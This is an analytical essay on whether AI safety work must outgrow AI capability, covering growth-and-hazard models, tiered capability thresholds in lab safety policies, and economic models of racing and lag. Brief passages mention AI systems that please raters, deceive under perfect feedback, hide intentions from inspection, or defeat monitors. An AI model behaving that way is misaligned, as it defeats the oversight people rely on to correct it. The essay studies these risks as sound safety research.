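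The most useful criticism of Carey's rule is that it gives every possible future the same weight, although a project can change the outcome only in futures where success is a close call. Those may be futures in which the world shifts much more effort to safety before AI becomes dangerous. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, safety stays at 3% of cumulative effort and the world fails whatever the project does. In the other, safety reaches 40% and the outcome is very close. A project that devotes 20% of its effort to safety is well above today's average, but it does harm on balance because it lowers safety's share in the second future, the only one where the project can affect the outcome. Carey's half-and-half project still passes, but by a much smaller margin than a comparison with 3% suggests.

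## What if the work required outgrows capability?

If the work required grows faster than capability, any constant share of effort eventually becomes too small. The required safety tax is R(C)/C, or R1 × C^(q−1). With q = 1.5, it rises about 3.2-fold for every tenfold increase in capability. If the required tax were 3% today (an invented figure), it would be about 9.5% after one tenfold increase, 30% after two and 95% after three.

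The clearest formal treatment of this case is a model of economic growth. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), Leopold Aschenbrenner asked whether growth raises the risk of an existential catastrophe, which would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. He later revised the paper with the economist Philip Trammell.

### The power-law hazard model

Aschenbrenner divides the economy into a sector that makes consumption goods and a sector that makes safety goods, such as pollution controls, nuclear treaties and laboratory protection. Each sector has workers who produce the goods and scientists who improve the technology. The hazard rate, h, depends on what both sectors produce:

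h = constant × C^ε × H^(−β)

In this formula, C is total consumption, which stands in for dangerous technology, and H is total safety output. A 1% rise in consumption raises the hazard rate by about ε%, and a 1% rise in safety output lowers it by about β%. Aschenbrenner uses totals rather than per-person amounts because the risk of a nuclear winter, for example, depends on how many weapons exist.

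Holding h constant and solving for H gives

H = constant × C^(ε/β)

This is a power-law requirement with q = ε/β. If ε is 1.5 and β is 1, a tenfold increase in C requires about 32 (10^1.5) times as much safety output. With only ten times as much, the hazard rate would be 3.2 times as high. Someone who tolerates less risk needs more safety output at every level of C, but q stays the same, so the contours on Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic graph are parallel lines.

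Aschenbrenner's C does not stand for AI capability, so treating it as capability requires several assumptions. One is that a 1% improvement in AI raises the hazard rate by a fixed percentage at every level of capability. Another is that catastrophe remains possible in every future year, whereas some models concentrate the danger in a single AI takeoff. H is safety output at a given moment, while S is the cumulative effort that goes into it. If safety output rises only with the square root of effort, a requirement with q = 1.5 in output has q = 3 in effort.

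### What happens with a fixed share

Suppose society always assigns the same fractions of its workers and scientists to safety. Both sectors then eventually grow at the same rate as the economy, and the hazard rate grows at

(ε − β) × the growth rate of the economy

Aschenbrenner calls ε − β the scale effect of existential risk. If it is negative, growth shrinks the hazard rate towards zero. If it is positive, the hazard rate grows exponentially however large the fixed share is, because a larger share only lowers the rate's starting point.

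The hazard rate stays constant only if ε and β are equal, which is the proportional case, q = 1. Earlier economic work on catastrophes assumed that a constant tax on consumption could permanently avert each one. Aschenbrenner calls this a knife-edge assumption, because any difference between ε and β eventually makes the hazard rate fall toward zero or grow without limit.

Even a constant hazard rate is eventually fatal. The probability of surviving to a given date is e^(−total hazard), where the total is the sum of the hazard rate over all the years until then. At 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 0.01% chance of lasting 10,000. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the total over all future time is finite, which requires the hazard rate to fall fast enough. Halving it every time the elapsed time doubles is too slow, because each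 doubling adds the same amount to the total. An exponential decline is fast enough. In Carey's model, by contrast, a share that is large enough at one time remains sufficient from then on.

The table illustrates the three cases with invented numbers. In each case, β is 1, the economy grows 2% a year, the share of safety work is fixed, and the hazard rate starts at 0.1% a year.

| ε | q | Change in hazard rate | Catastrophe within 100 years | Within 300 years | Ever |
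|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | falls 1% a year | 6% | 9% | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | none | 10% | 26% | certain |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | rises 1% a year | 16% | 85% | certain |

The rows differ by only ten percentage points over a century, so q matters much less to a planner who cares mainly about the next few decades than to one who cares about the distant future. Long-run survival in the last row requires safety output to grow faster than the constant-hazard curve. If consumption grows 2% a year, safety output must grow 3% a year to hold the hazard rate steady and 4% to reduce it by 1% a year.

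Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably greater than β. Over the past century, economic output and the danger technology poses to civilisation both seem to have risen greatly, while the share of output spent on safety seems to have risen from almost nothing. His formula implies that ε is greater than β if the hazard rate rose and safety's share did not fall. But he found no good data on safety spending, and nobody can observe the hazard rate.

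### When a richer society can bring risk down

A society can change the share of its resources that it spends on safety. Aschenbrenner works out the allocation that would maximise the welfare of a typical person who discounts the future. The result depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above one, further gains in consumption matter less and less compared with staying alive, so people want to spend more on safety. With γ = 2, doubling consumption raises the concern for safety about as much as cutting the discount rate from 2% to 1%.

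Workers and scientists therefore move into safety until nearly everyone works there. Consumption keeps growing, but more slowly than safety output. The hazard rate rises at first but eventually falls exponentially. Aschenbrenner calls this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar pattern that some economists see in pollution. If γ is one or less, people still move into safety, but too slowly. If ε also exceeds β, the hazard rate settles at a positive level and catastrophe is eventually certain.

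Aschenbrenner's simulation sets ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3, so q is about 1.33, with γ at 1.5 and a hazard rate of about 0.1% today. The hazard rate keeps rising for hundreds of years before it falls, and humanity's chance of long-run survival is 19.3%. If the population grows at 2% instead of 1% for thirty years, that chance rises to 20.8%, because people become rich enough to pay for safety sooner. A boom followed by an equal slowdown lowers the chance of survival by about 0.17 percentage points, because it adds risk without leaving society any richer. He chose the parameters for illustration, so the direction of these effects matters more than their size.

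If q is too high, even moving everyone into safety fails. In the model, larger populations produce more ideas, so output per person eventually grows at r times the growth rate of the population, n. With nearly everyone working on safety, safety output can grow at most at (1 + r) × n. Total consumption has to grow at least at n, or living standards fall without end. The hazard rate can then fall only if ε × n is less than β × (1 + r) × n, which simplifies to

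q < 1 + r

Aschenbrenner cites a range of 0.5 to 2 for r, so the highest manageable q is between 1.5 and 3. He suspects the low end is more realistic, because research seems to be getting harder in many fields. The worked example with q = 1.5 would then be exactly at the limit.

This limit depends heavily on the link between ideas and population. Trammell tried a variant with a constant population and productivity that grows by itself. In this variant, consumption can stay constant without anyone becoming poorer while safety output keeps growing. He found, provisionally, that catastrophe was no longer inevitable at high values of q if γ was large enough. AI systems that do research would also break the link, since their number need not depend on the number of people.

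The optimal allocation is also a best case. Safety benefits everyone, including people who pay nothing for it, so countries and companies tend to provide too little. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this, but some critics think it undermines the whole analysis. They point out that a world choosing collectively between consumption and danger would have no nuclear arsenals, and that competition can push countries to take risks however rich they are.

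### State risk and transition risk

The later versions of the paper distinguish two kinds of risk from technology. State risk depends on the technology that exists at a given time, as when countries hold nuclear weapons. Transition risk comes from developing something new, such as through an experiment that could go wrong.

With state risk alone, moving faster means spending less time at each dangerous level. If a stretch of technological development carries a hazard rate of 0.1% a year and takes 100 years, it adds 0.1 to the total hazard. At twice the speed, it takes 50 years and adds 0.05. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) conclude that acceleration lowers the total hazard if that total is finite, and that a temporary acceleration makes no difference if the total is infinite. Staying permanently at any level with a positive hazard rate makes catastrophe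 certain.

They stress that the acceleration has to be balanced, speeding up everything that affects the hazard rate. In their counterexample, the hazard rate is technology multiplied by a safety factor of 1/(1 + t)², where t is time, so safety improves on a fixed schedule. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and survival is impossible. AI would resemble this example if some safety research took a fixed number of years however fast capability advanced.

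The 2024 version also replaces safety goods with policy. If A is the level of technology and x is the fraction of possible consumption that policy allows, then

h = constant × A^α × x^β

where β is greater than α. Holding the hazard rate constant requires x to fall as A^(−α/β). Take α = 1 and β = 2, and suppose that policy allows all possible consumption at first. After a hundredfold advance in technology, society has to give up 90% of the consumption it could have, although it still consumes ten times as much as before. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that humanity escapes extinction in this model only if x approaches zero fast enough. The share of output given up for safety therefore approaches 100%, much as the share of people working on safety does in the 2019 model.

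Transition risk complicates the case for speed. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, running the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, but never running them avoids it. Faster growth becomes more dangerous if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, perhaps because people have less time to notice problems. In that case, the growth rate that minimises risk can be finite, but it stays positive as long as there is any state risk, according to a passage from the latest version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

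A simple case shows why. Let the state hazard be s per year and the transition hazard c × g² per year, where g is the speed of technological development. Crossing one unit of technology takes 1/g years, so it adds

s/g + c × g

to the total hazard. Going slowly makes the first term large and going fast makes the second large. The sum is smallest when g = √(s/c), the speed at which the two hazard rates are equal. In the December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster development raises consumption and lowers total risk at the same time.

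This does not show that pausing AI would be dangerous. In the 2019 model, general stagnation is fatal because safety technology also stops improving. If C is read as AI capability and only capability stopped growing, the same formula would give the opposite result. With β = 1 and safety output growing 3% a year, a hazard rate of 0.1% would fall by 3% a year, and the total hazard over all future time would be about 0.03.

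### Milder forms of the hazard

Growiec and Prettner consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner should accept in return for the growth it brings. In one of their scenarios, such AI has taken over the economy and does nothing about the side effects of growth, so safety output drops out of the formula. They regard Aschenbrenner's power law as only one option and use two more conservative forms in their calculations:

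h = ε × log C

h = m × (1 − e^(−ζ(C−1)))

In the logarithmic form, exponential growth in consumption makes the hazard rate rise linearly instead of exponentially. In the bounded form, the hazard rate levels off at m, and ζ sets how quickly it gets there. Extinction is still eventually certain in both forms. In the logarithmic form with ε = 0.001 and consumption starting at C = 1, humanity's expected survival time is about 280 years if consumption grows 2% a year and about 72 years if it grows 30% a year.

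These forms give a very different requirement curve if safety output divides the hazard rate, as in Aschenbrenner's model. With β = 1, holding the logarithmic hazard steady takes twice as much safety output when C rises from 10 to 100, but only a third more when it rises from 1,000 to 10,000. With a power law and ε = 1.5, each of those steps takes 32 times as much. In the bounded form, the requirement stops growing once the hazard rate is close to m, so it becomes a fixed requirement. Whether safety work has to outgrow capability can therefore depend on how the danger changes at capability levels nobody has seen.

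A milder hazard does not make the planner much more tolerant of risk. If AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and the discount rate is 3%, a planner with γ = 1.5 accepts a bounded hazard only if m is below about 0.009% a year. With γ = 1, the limit is about 1.7%, nearly 200 times as high. A planner with γ = 1.5 therefore has strong reasons to put resources into safety even if the hazard rate never exceeds a low ceiling.

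### Objections to the power law

According to a *Summary* of his *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that growth in technology, rather than in consumption, plausibly drives the most worrying risks. If he is right, a rich society's willingness to consume less gives little reason to expect those risks to fall. Defenders of the 2019 formula reply that a design does no harm until someone builds it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the 2024 version, which makes the hazard rate depend on technology and policy, answers the objection.

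Other critics ask why danger should depend on the level of output rather than on how fast it rises. Defenders imagine a world that spends ten times as much on AI development but devotes 80% of the spending to checking that new systems do what people expect. Progress would be rapid, yet risk might not increase. The example is persuasive only if spending can produce those checks as quickly as it produces capability.

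The most serious doubts concern the assumption that the exponents are constant. Total consumption does not show which goods people make, and some are far safer than others. A society could ban the most dangerous technologies and grow by other means, which would lower ε without increasing safety output. AI developers have a similar choice if they can reach the same capability with designs that are easier to control. The order in which technologies arrive and the strength of institutions may also matter more than any total.

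β can also change. Today's safety methods may be weak and later ones powerful, perhaps because mature AI helps to develop them. An analyst who measured both exponents perfectly today could then find a q above the manageable limit and wrongly conclude that catastrophe was inevitable, when the world only had to get through a dangerous period. If methods that work well on present systems stop working on stronger ones, the analyst could instead wrongly conclude that the risk was manageable.

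## What if each capability tier needs new safety methods?

Under a step requirement, safety work that is enough today stays enough across a range of capability, then suddenly falls short. People usually expect steps because safety methods have limits, such as when an AI's answers become too hard for people to check.

### The step model

Let J be the effective work that each tier needs, and let t be the transfer fraction, the share of earlier work that still counts in the next tier. (This t is unrelated to the safety tax.) Effective work in a tier is the work done on that tier's own methods plus t times the effective work from the tier below. A field that has just met the requirement in one tier therefore starts the next with t × J and has to do another (1 − t) × J. The total requirement in tier k is

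Rk = J × (1 + (k − 1) × (1 − t))

If t, the share of safety work that carries over from one tier to the next, is 100%, the requirement is fixed. If t is zero, researchers start again in every tier. Suppose that J, the work needed to make one tier safe from scratch, is 100 units and t is 20%. The first tier then needs 100 units and each later tier needs 80, so five tiers need 420 units, compared with 100 if everything transfers and 500 if nothing does.

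Equal steps are not especially demanding in the long run. If each tier covers a tenfold rise in capability and adds only 80 units of safety work, the required safety tax falls as capability grows. For the requirement to keep pace with capability, each step would have to be about ten times as large as the one before. The main danger is that AI enters a new tier before anyone has done the extra 80 units of work.

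Suppose a field has done 100 units of work on tier 1's methods when AI is about to enter tier 2. The field needs to do 80 units on tier 2's methods before tier 2 systems can cause a catastrophe. It will do between 0 and 100 in that time, with every amount equally likely, so it has a 20% chance of success.

| Where one extra unit goes | Effective units added in tier 2 | Fall in the probability of catastrophe |
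|---|---|---|
| Tier 1's methods, just before the boundary | 0.2 | 0.2 points |
| Tier 2's methods, just before the boundary | 1 | 1 point |
| Tier 2's methods, just after the boundary | 1 | 1 point |
| Tier 1's methods, just after the boundary | 0.2 | 0.2 points |

An analyst who considered only tier 1 would value all four at zero, because the field has already met that tier's requirement. The choice of methods matters even more for a large project. Eighty extra units on tier 2's methods raise the chance of success from 20% to 100%, compared with only 36% for the same number on tier 1's methods.

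In the example, work done before the boundary counts as much as work done after it. In practice, early researchers have no tier 2 system to study. If half of their work is misdirected, a unit of early work is worth only half a point. But if researchers wait, they may have no time to do the work after the boundary.

### Ten levels of difficulty

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, described alignment difficulty as a spectrum of scenarios from very easy to impossible. Nobody knows which scenario is true, so he sees alignment research as covering them one after another, starting with the easy ones. He advises supporting methods just beyond those that researchers would work on anyway.

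Sammy Martin expanded the spectrum into a scale in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023). Each level corresponds to a method that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI that could profoundly change the world.

| Level | Method that is enough | Why easier methods fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training without clearly bad goals | |
| 2 | Human feedback on the system's behaviour in many situations | Crude instructions miss unusual cases |
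| 3 | AI-generated imitations of human feedback | Human feedback is too sparse and unclear |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise work they can't judge alone | Systems learn to please their human raters |
| 5 | Scalable oversight improved by AI researchers | People can't devise good enough oversight alone |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects the model's internal workings | Systems deceive even when feedback on their behaviour is perfect |
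| 7 | Contained experiments on dangerous systems | Systems hide their intentions from inspection |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how systems generalise | Problems appear too suddenly, or only after release |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning | Deep learning systems can't be aligned |
| 10 | None | Alignment is impossible in principle |

The scale mainly ranks possible worlds, so uncertainty about the right level is compatible with a single fixed threshold. It supports the idea that requirements rise in steps only if more sophisticated systems belong higher on the scale, which Martin finds plausible. He put GPT-4 between levels 2 and 3, about the level that methods in use at the time could handle, and suggested that a GPT-4.5 might need level 5. Alignment would then mean keeping the best available methods ahead of the level that the newest systems require.

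Martin expects later methods to include earlier ones. Scalable oversight, for instance, will probably rely on AI components trained with human feedback, which suggests a transfer fraction above zero. He also expects the steps to be uneven, with big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8, although he presents the ordering as a guess.

Work on the wrong tier's methods can also do harm. Martin points out that an inadequate method makes a system look aligned for a while and often makes it more useful, so improving the method can speed up AI and hide problems. In the two-tier example, suppose an extra unit of work on tier 1's methods brings the danger forward, so the field does 0.3 fewer units of tier 2 work. The extra unit's gain of 0.2 percentage points then becomes a loss of 0.1 points.

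Martin reports that Jan Leike and others think people may never have to develop the upper levels' methods themselves if they can hand alignment research to AI first.

### The sharp left turn

The jump between levels 7 and 8 corresponds to what Nate Soares of MIRI calls the sharp left turn. In his scenario, a system suddenly becomes much more general and strategically aware, and the methods that kept weaker versions aligned stop working. Soares argues that capability generalises further than alignment because false beliefs and bad plans lead to errors that a system can learn from in every field, while nothing comparable corrects goals that differ from its developers'. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, but humans invented contraception once they became intelligent enough.

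In the step model, a sharp left turn means that the transfer fraction is near zero and there is almost no time to work after the boundary. An extra unit of work just after the boundary is then worthless. The field succeeds only if it did nearly all 100 units of tier 2 work before the boundary, when it had no tier 2 system to test.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects the evolutionary analogy. He argues that humans advanced suddenly because culture let each generation pass on what it had learned, which had hardly been possible earlier in evolution. AI developers already train systems on humanity's accumulated knowledge, so he sees no reason to expect the same leap. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead suggest that a system with the right goals before the transition would want to preserve them and might help to do so. That would raise the transfer fraction, but only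 if developers had given the system the right goals and not merely good behaviour in tests.

Very fast progress alone would not confirm Soares's scenario. Martin distinguishes the sharp left turn from a rapid but continuous acceleration in which AI does a growing share of the research. That acceleration would leave less time for safety work in every tier, but old methods would not necessarily fail all at once.

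### Tiers in laboratories' safety policies

AI companies' safety policies have a similar tiered structure. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards once a model passed set capability thresholds. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level and defined the early ones in detail. Anthropic (2026) explains that the policy left level 4 and above largely undefined because safeguards were hard to specify for models several generations away. Anthropic activated level 3 safeguards in May 2025, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons.

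The original policy also required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive argued that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

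Anthropic still maps capabilities to safeguards, but presents the map as a recommendation for the whole industry and separately lists what it will do regardless of others. It believes one company may be unable to provide some of the safeguards for the higher tiers. The policy now relies on public safety goals and on risk reports every three to six months. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026).

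Later that year, Anthropic did choose to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. But *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a newly trained frontier model for capability research. Such a delay gives the field time for safety work near a boundary between capability tiers, but the company decides case by case how long the delay lasts.

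OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two main thresholds. Models with "High" capability needed safeguards before release, and those with "Critical" capability also needed them during development. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, also revised in 2025, ties stronger security and deployment measures to thresholds called Critical Capability Levels.

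### The biology thresholds

Anthropic's biology thresholds are an example of capability tiers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, while a CB-2 model could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

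In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed the model in CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as the two releases before it, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. This fits a step requirement, under which the safeguards needed stay the same within a tier.

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November and also stayed below CB-2, although its test results had improved. In one exercise, expert teams used the model on demanding research tasks, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how novel its ideus were. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what score would have triggered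 the threshold, and doubted that this way of testing would reveal a sudden jump in capability in advance.

Safeguards depend on more than a model's capability tier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards for general users, while approved organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos. Safeguards can also change when the model does not. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology.

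### Are the steps only administrative?

These policies don't show that the difficulty itself rises in steps. Companies need rules that staff can follow, and a short list of tiers is easier to apply than a continuous curve. A company might therefore use tiers even if the requirement were proportional to capability. If each tier covered a tenfold range of capability, its safeguards would have to be strong enough for the top of the range, so they would be ten times as strong as necessary at the bottom.

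Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, treat capability thresholds as proxies for risk. Setting a threshold involves deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to count the cost of safeguards and how to handle uncertainty. In their example from UK nuclear power, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million, although the physics of a reactor does not change at either number. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template from an organisation that tests AI systems, leaves the definitions of hazardous capabilities blank for companies to fill in.

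Anthropic's experience also suggests that the boundaries between tiers are administrative. It revised the definition of its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026, which could change a model's tier without changing the model. It also describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where models pass most quick tests but longer studies remain inconclusive and finish only after stronger models are available. In November it announced that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this announcement on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, and made it a day after judging in a system card that its newest model fell short.

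Still, crossing some thresholds may require a different kind of work. A filter against known weapons can use a list of dangerous topics, but nobody can list weapons that do not exist yet. Security against the most capable state attackers may also need methods that companies lack. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND's judgement that the highest of its security standards is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies.

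Developing a new safety method does not always require a large step. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own classifiers as effectively as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined, partly to prepare for more sophisticated attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that an automated system achieved this by October, ahead of the January 2027 target. This new method was developed within eight months, although a state's attackers would be harder to match than bug bounty participants.

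In practice, the boundaries between tiers may also blur when an AI does many tasks. People may lose the ability to check its mathematics before they lose the ability to check its legal advice. The total safety work required could then rise fairly smoothly, even if each task has a sharp boundary.

### Telling a step from a steep curve

Two measurements can't distinguish a step from a steep smooth curve. Suppose a model twice as capable as its predecessor needs eight times as much safety work to reach the same level of risk. A power law with q = 3 fits, because 2^3 = 8, but so does a single step. Testing a model about 1.4 times as capable as the first would help distinguish the two. It would need about 2.8 times as much work as the first under the power law, but either the same amount or eight times as much under a single step. Developers could fill such gaps between releases by testing versions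 saved during training.

A statistical test for steps in the safety work required must allow the level to jump at the boundary between capability tiers, as well as allowing the slope to change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results and found a change of slope, with loss falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. A test for steps would also need measurements of safety effort plotted against capability, whereas their data show training loss over time.

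A pass-or-fail measure can make a smooth decline look like a step. Suppose a monitor must judge 20 actions correctly to prevent a disaster. If its accuracy on each action falls from 99% to 90%, its chance of getting all 20 right falls from 82% to 12%. Researchers should record accuracy on individual actions as well as overall success. They can also test several existing methods, unchanged, on increasingly capable models. If unrelated methods all work well up to the same capability level and then fail, a true step is more likely. If they weaken at different levels, the safety work required probably rises more smoothly.

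A smooth curve can give developers more warning than a true step. On a smooth curve, safeguards begin to fail more often before they become inadequate, so a developer that tests frequently can detect the problem early. Before a true step, the same tests can keep giving good results up to the boundary. But a steep curve gives little more warning than a step if capability passes through the whole steep part between two rounds of tests.

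## What if risk depends on how far safety lags behind capability?

Under a pass-or-fail requirement, a field 1% short of the necessary safety work counts the same as one 90% short. Economic models published in autumn 2026 drop that assumption. In these models, a developer can push capability beyond what its safety work covers and survive for a while, but the danger accumulates for as long as the gap remains.

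### A safety threshold that moves

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two AI companies that choose how fast to advance. Each can change its speed at any time, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). The safety threshold is the capability up to which there is no risk, given the state of alignment research and of institutions, so it resembles the limit of Carlsmith's safety range. It advances at a fixed speed g, between zero and one, whatever the companies do. The lag is the capability of the more advanced company minus the threshold, and the hazard rate is

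hazard = 0 if lag ≤ 0

hazard = λ0 + φ(lag) if lag > 0

λ0 allows for a jump in danger as soon as capability passes the threshold. φ starts at zero and never falls as the lag grows, but it is concave, so each further unit of lag adds no more danger than the one before.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold advances one unit a year and each unit of lag adds 0.01 to the yearly hazard rate. Companies that stay five units above the threshold face a hazard rate of 0.05 a year, which gives a 63% chance of catastrophe over 20 years. If they pause instead, the threshold catches up in five years and the total hazard is 0.125, which gives a 12% chance. If they pause at ten units above, catching up takes ten years and the chance is 39%. Doubling the lag doubles both the initial hazard rate and the length of the pause, so the total hazard quadruples. Safety work that reduces the lag from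 five units to four just before the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 12% to 8%. Under a pass-or-fail test, that work would have no value because the companies would already have failed.

Fudenberg and Koh do not say what a unit of capability is. If capability and the threshold are both logarithms, a constant lag is a constant ratio between the underlying quantities, and a lag of zero can represent Carey's proportional requirement or other power laws. With a growth exponent q of two, safety effort has to grow twice as fast as capability, in percentage terms, to hold the lag steady. A model of lag therefore changes the penalty for falling short without determining how much work it takes to keep up. That work does not appear in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the threshold moves at a fixed speed by itself.

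### Why companies may let the lag grow

Each company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. A catastrophe permanently ends both companies' profits, which is the only harm they consider. If both race instead of keeping to the threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If only one races, the other gives up growth of (1 − g)α by keeping to the threshold.

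These two amounts separate three regions. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as an effective hazard. This is the constant hazard rate at which a race starting at the threshold would be worth as much to a company as it is under the actual, rising hazard. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither company would gain by changing only its own.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
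|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both possible |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain because companies give up less growth by waiting for it. Between the cutoffs, both companies would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

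Under "racing only", the lag grows without end, so catastrophe is eventually certain, but the companies discount distant profits enough to accept that. Under the pacing strategy, two equally capable companies still race if they start far enough above the threshold. Waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and expose them to danger in the meantime, so a large lag can perpetuate itself.

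Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company whose new models stay hidden for a time L before release can race unnoticed and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing is sustainable only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the delay.

### Knowledge that scales the danger down

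Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes safety progress depend on what a laboratory spends on it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows one frontier from an AI that fully automates software engineering (F = 0) to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (F = 1). The hazard rate per month is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

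where S is safety knowledge, not effort. The first term in the brackets is the state risk of having a model of capability F in use, and the second is the transition risk of moving to a stronger one. Knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. Adding 0.69 to S, the natural logarithm of two, halves the hazard.

Gan's model also makes risk depend on lag. The logarithm of the hazard equals the logarithm of the unprotected danger minus safety knowledge, so the hazard rises exponentially with the gap between those two quantities. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard rises at most in proportion to the lag, apart from any initial jump. Another difference is that Gan's hazard never reaches zero, however far ahead safety is.

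Suppose a regulator sets a ceiling c on the monthly hazard. Rearranging the formula gives the knowledge required:

S ≥ ln([h(F) + k(F) × speed] / c)

The requirement depends on speed as well as capability. In Gan's scenario, with no safety knowledge, use of the final model alone would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling of 0.0492. Reducing that hazard to the ceiling takes at least 4.05 units of safety knowledge, enough to halve it about 5.8 times. If the laboratory reaches the model at full speed, speed adds an equal hazard, so one more halving is needed and the requirement rises to 4.74 units. A laboratory that devotes a constant 5% of its compute to safety has only about 1.55 units by then, and the hazard is 1.20 a month.

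A tenfold rise in unprotected danger always requires another 2.3 units of knowledge. At the 5% share, that takes about 27 months, whether the danger rises from 1 to 10 or from 100 to 1,000. If danger is a power of capability, the months of work required grow only with the logarithm of capability, more slowly than in any of the power-law cases with q above zero. The requirement grows much faster when measured in compute. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so a constant share uses about 22 times as much compute per month at the end of those 27 months as at the start.

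The difficulty in Gan's scenario is mainly a shortage of time. The takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, and the regulator allows at most 12 months of delay so that a rival cannot catch up. With all its compute in safety research, the laboratory would need 17.2 months to gain 4.05 units. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both the ceiling and the deadline. One plan works if research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. The laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety. Compute has quadrupled by then, so it can repeat its original path of development with an eighth of its compute and put the rest into safety. At 69% productivity, this plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

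### Where the numbers come from

Gan takes the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts. In that example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, with a 75% probability that humans lose control of AI. The probability would fall to about 40% if the government capped each company's risk, as judged by outside assessors.

Those two probabilities determine how productive safety research is in the model. A 75% probability corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, and 40% to 0.511. Gan treats the government's cap as a 12-month pause at the start, during which compute stops growing and safety research continues at its usual share. For the pause to lower total hazard from 1.386 to 0.511, each month of safety research has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. This rate follows from two judgments about risk and Gan's decision to represent the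 cap as a pause, and nobody has measured it.

The learning function is also an assumption:

rate of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)

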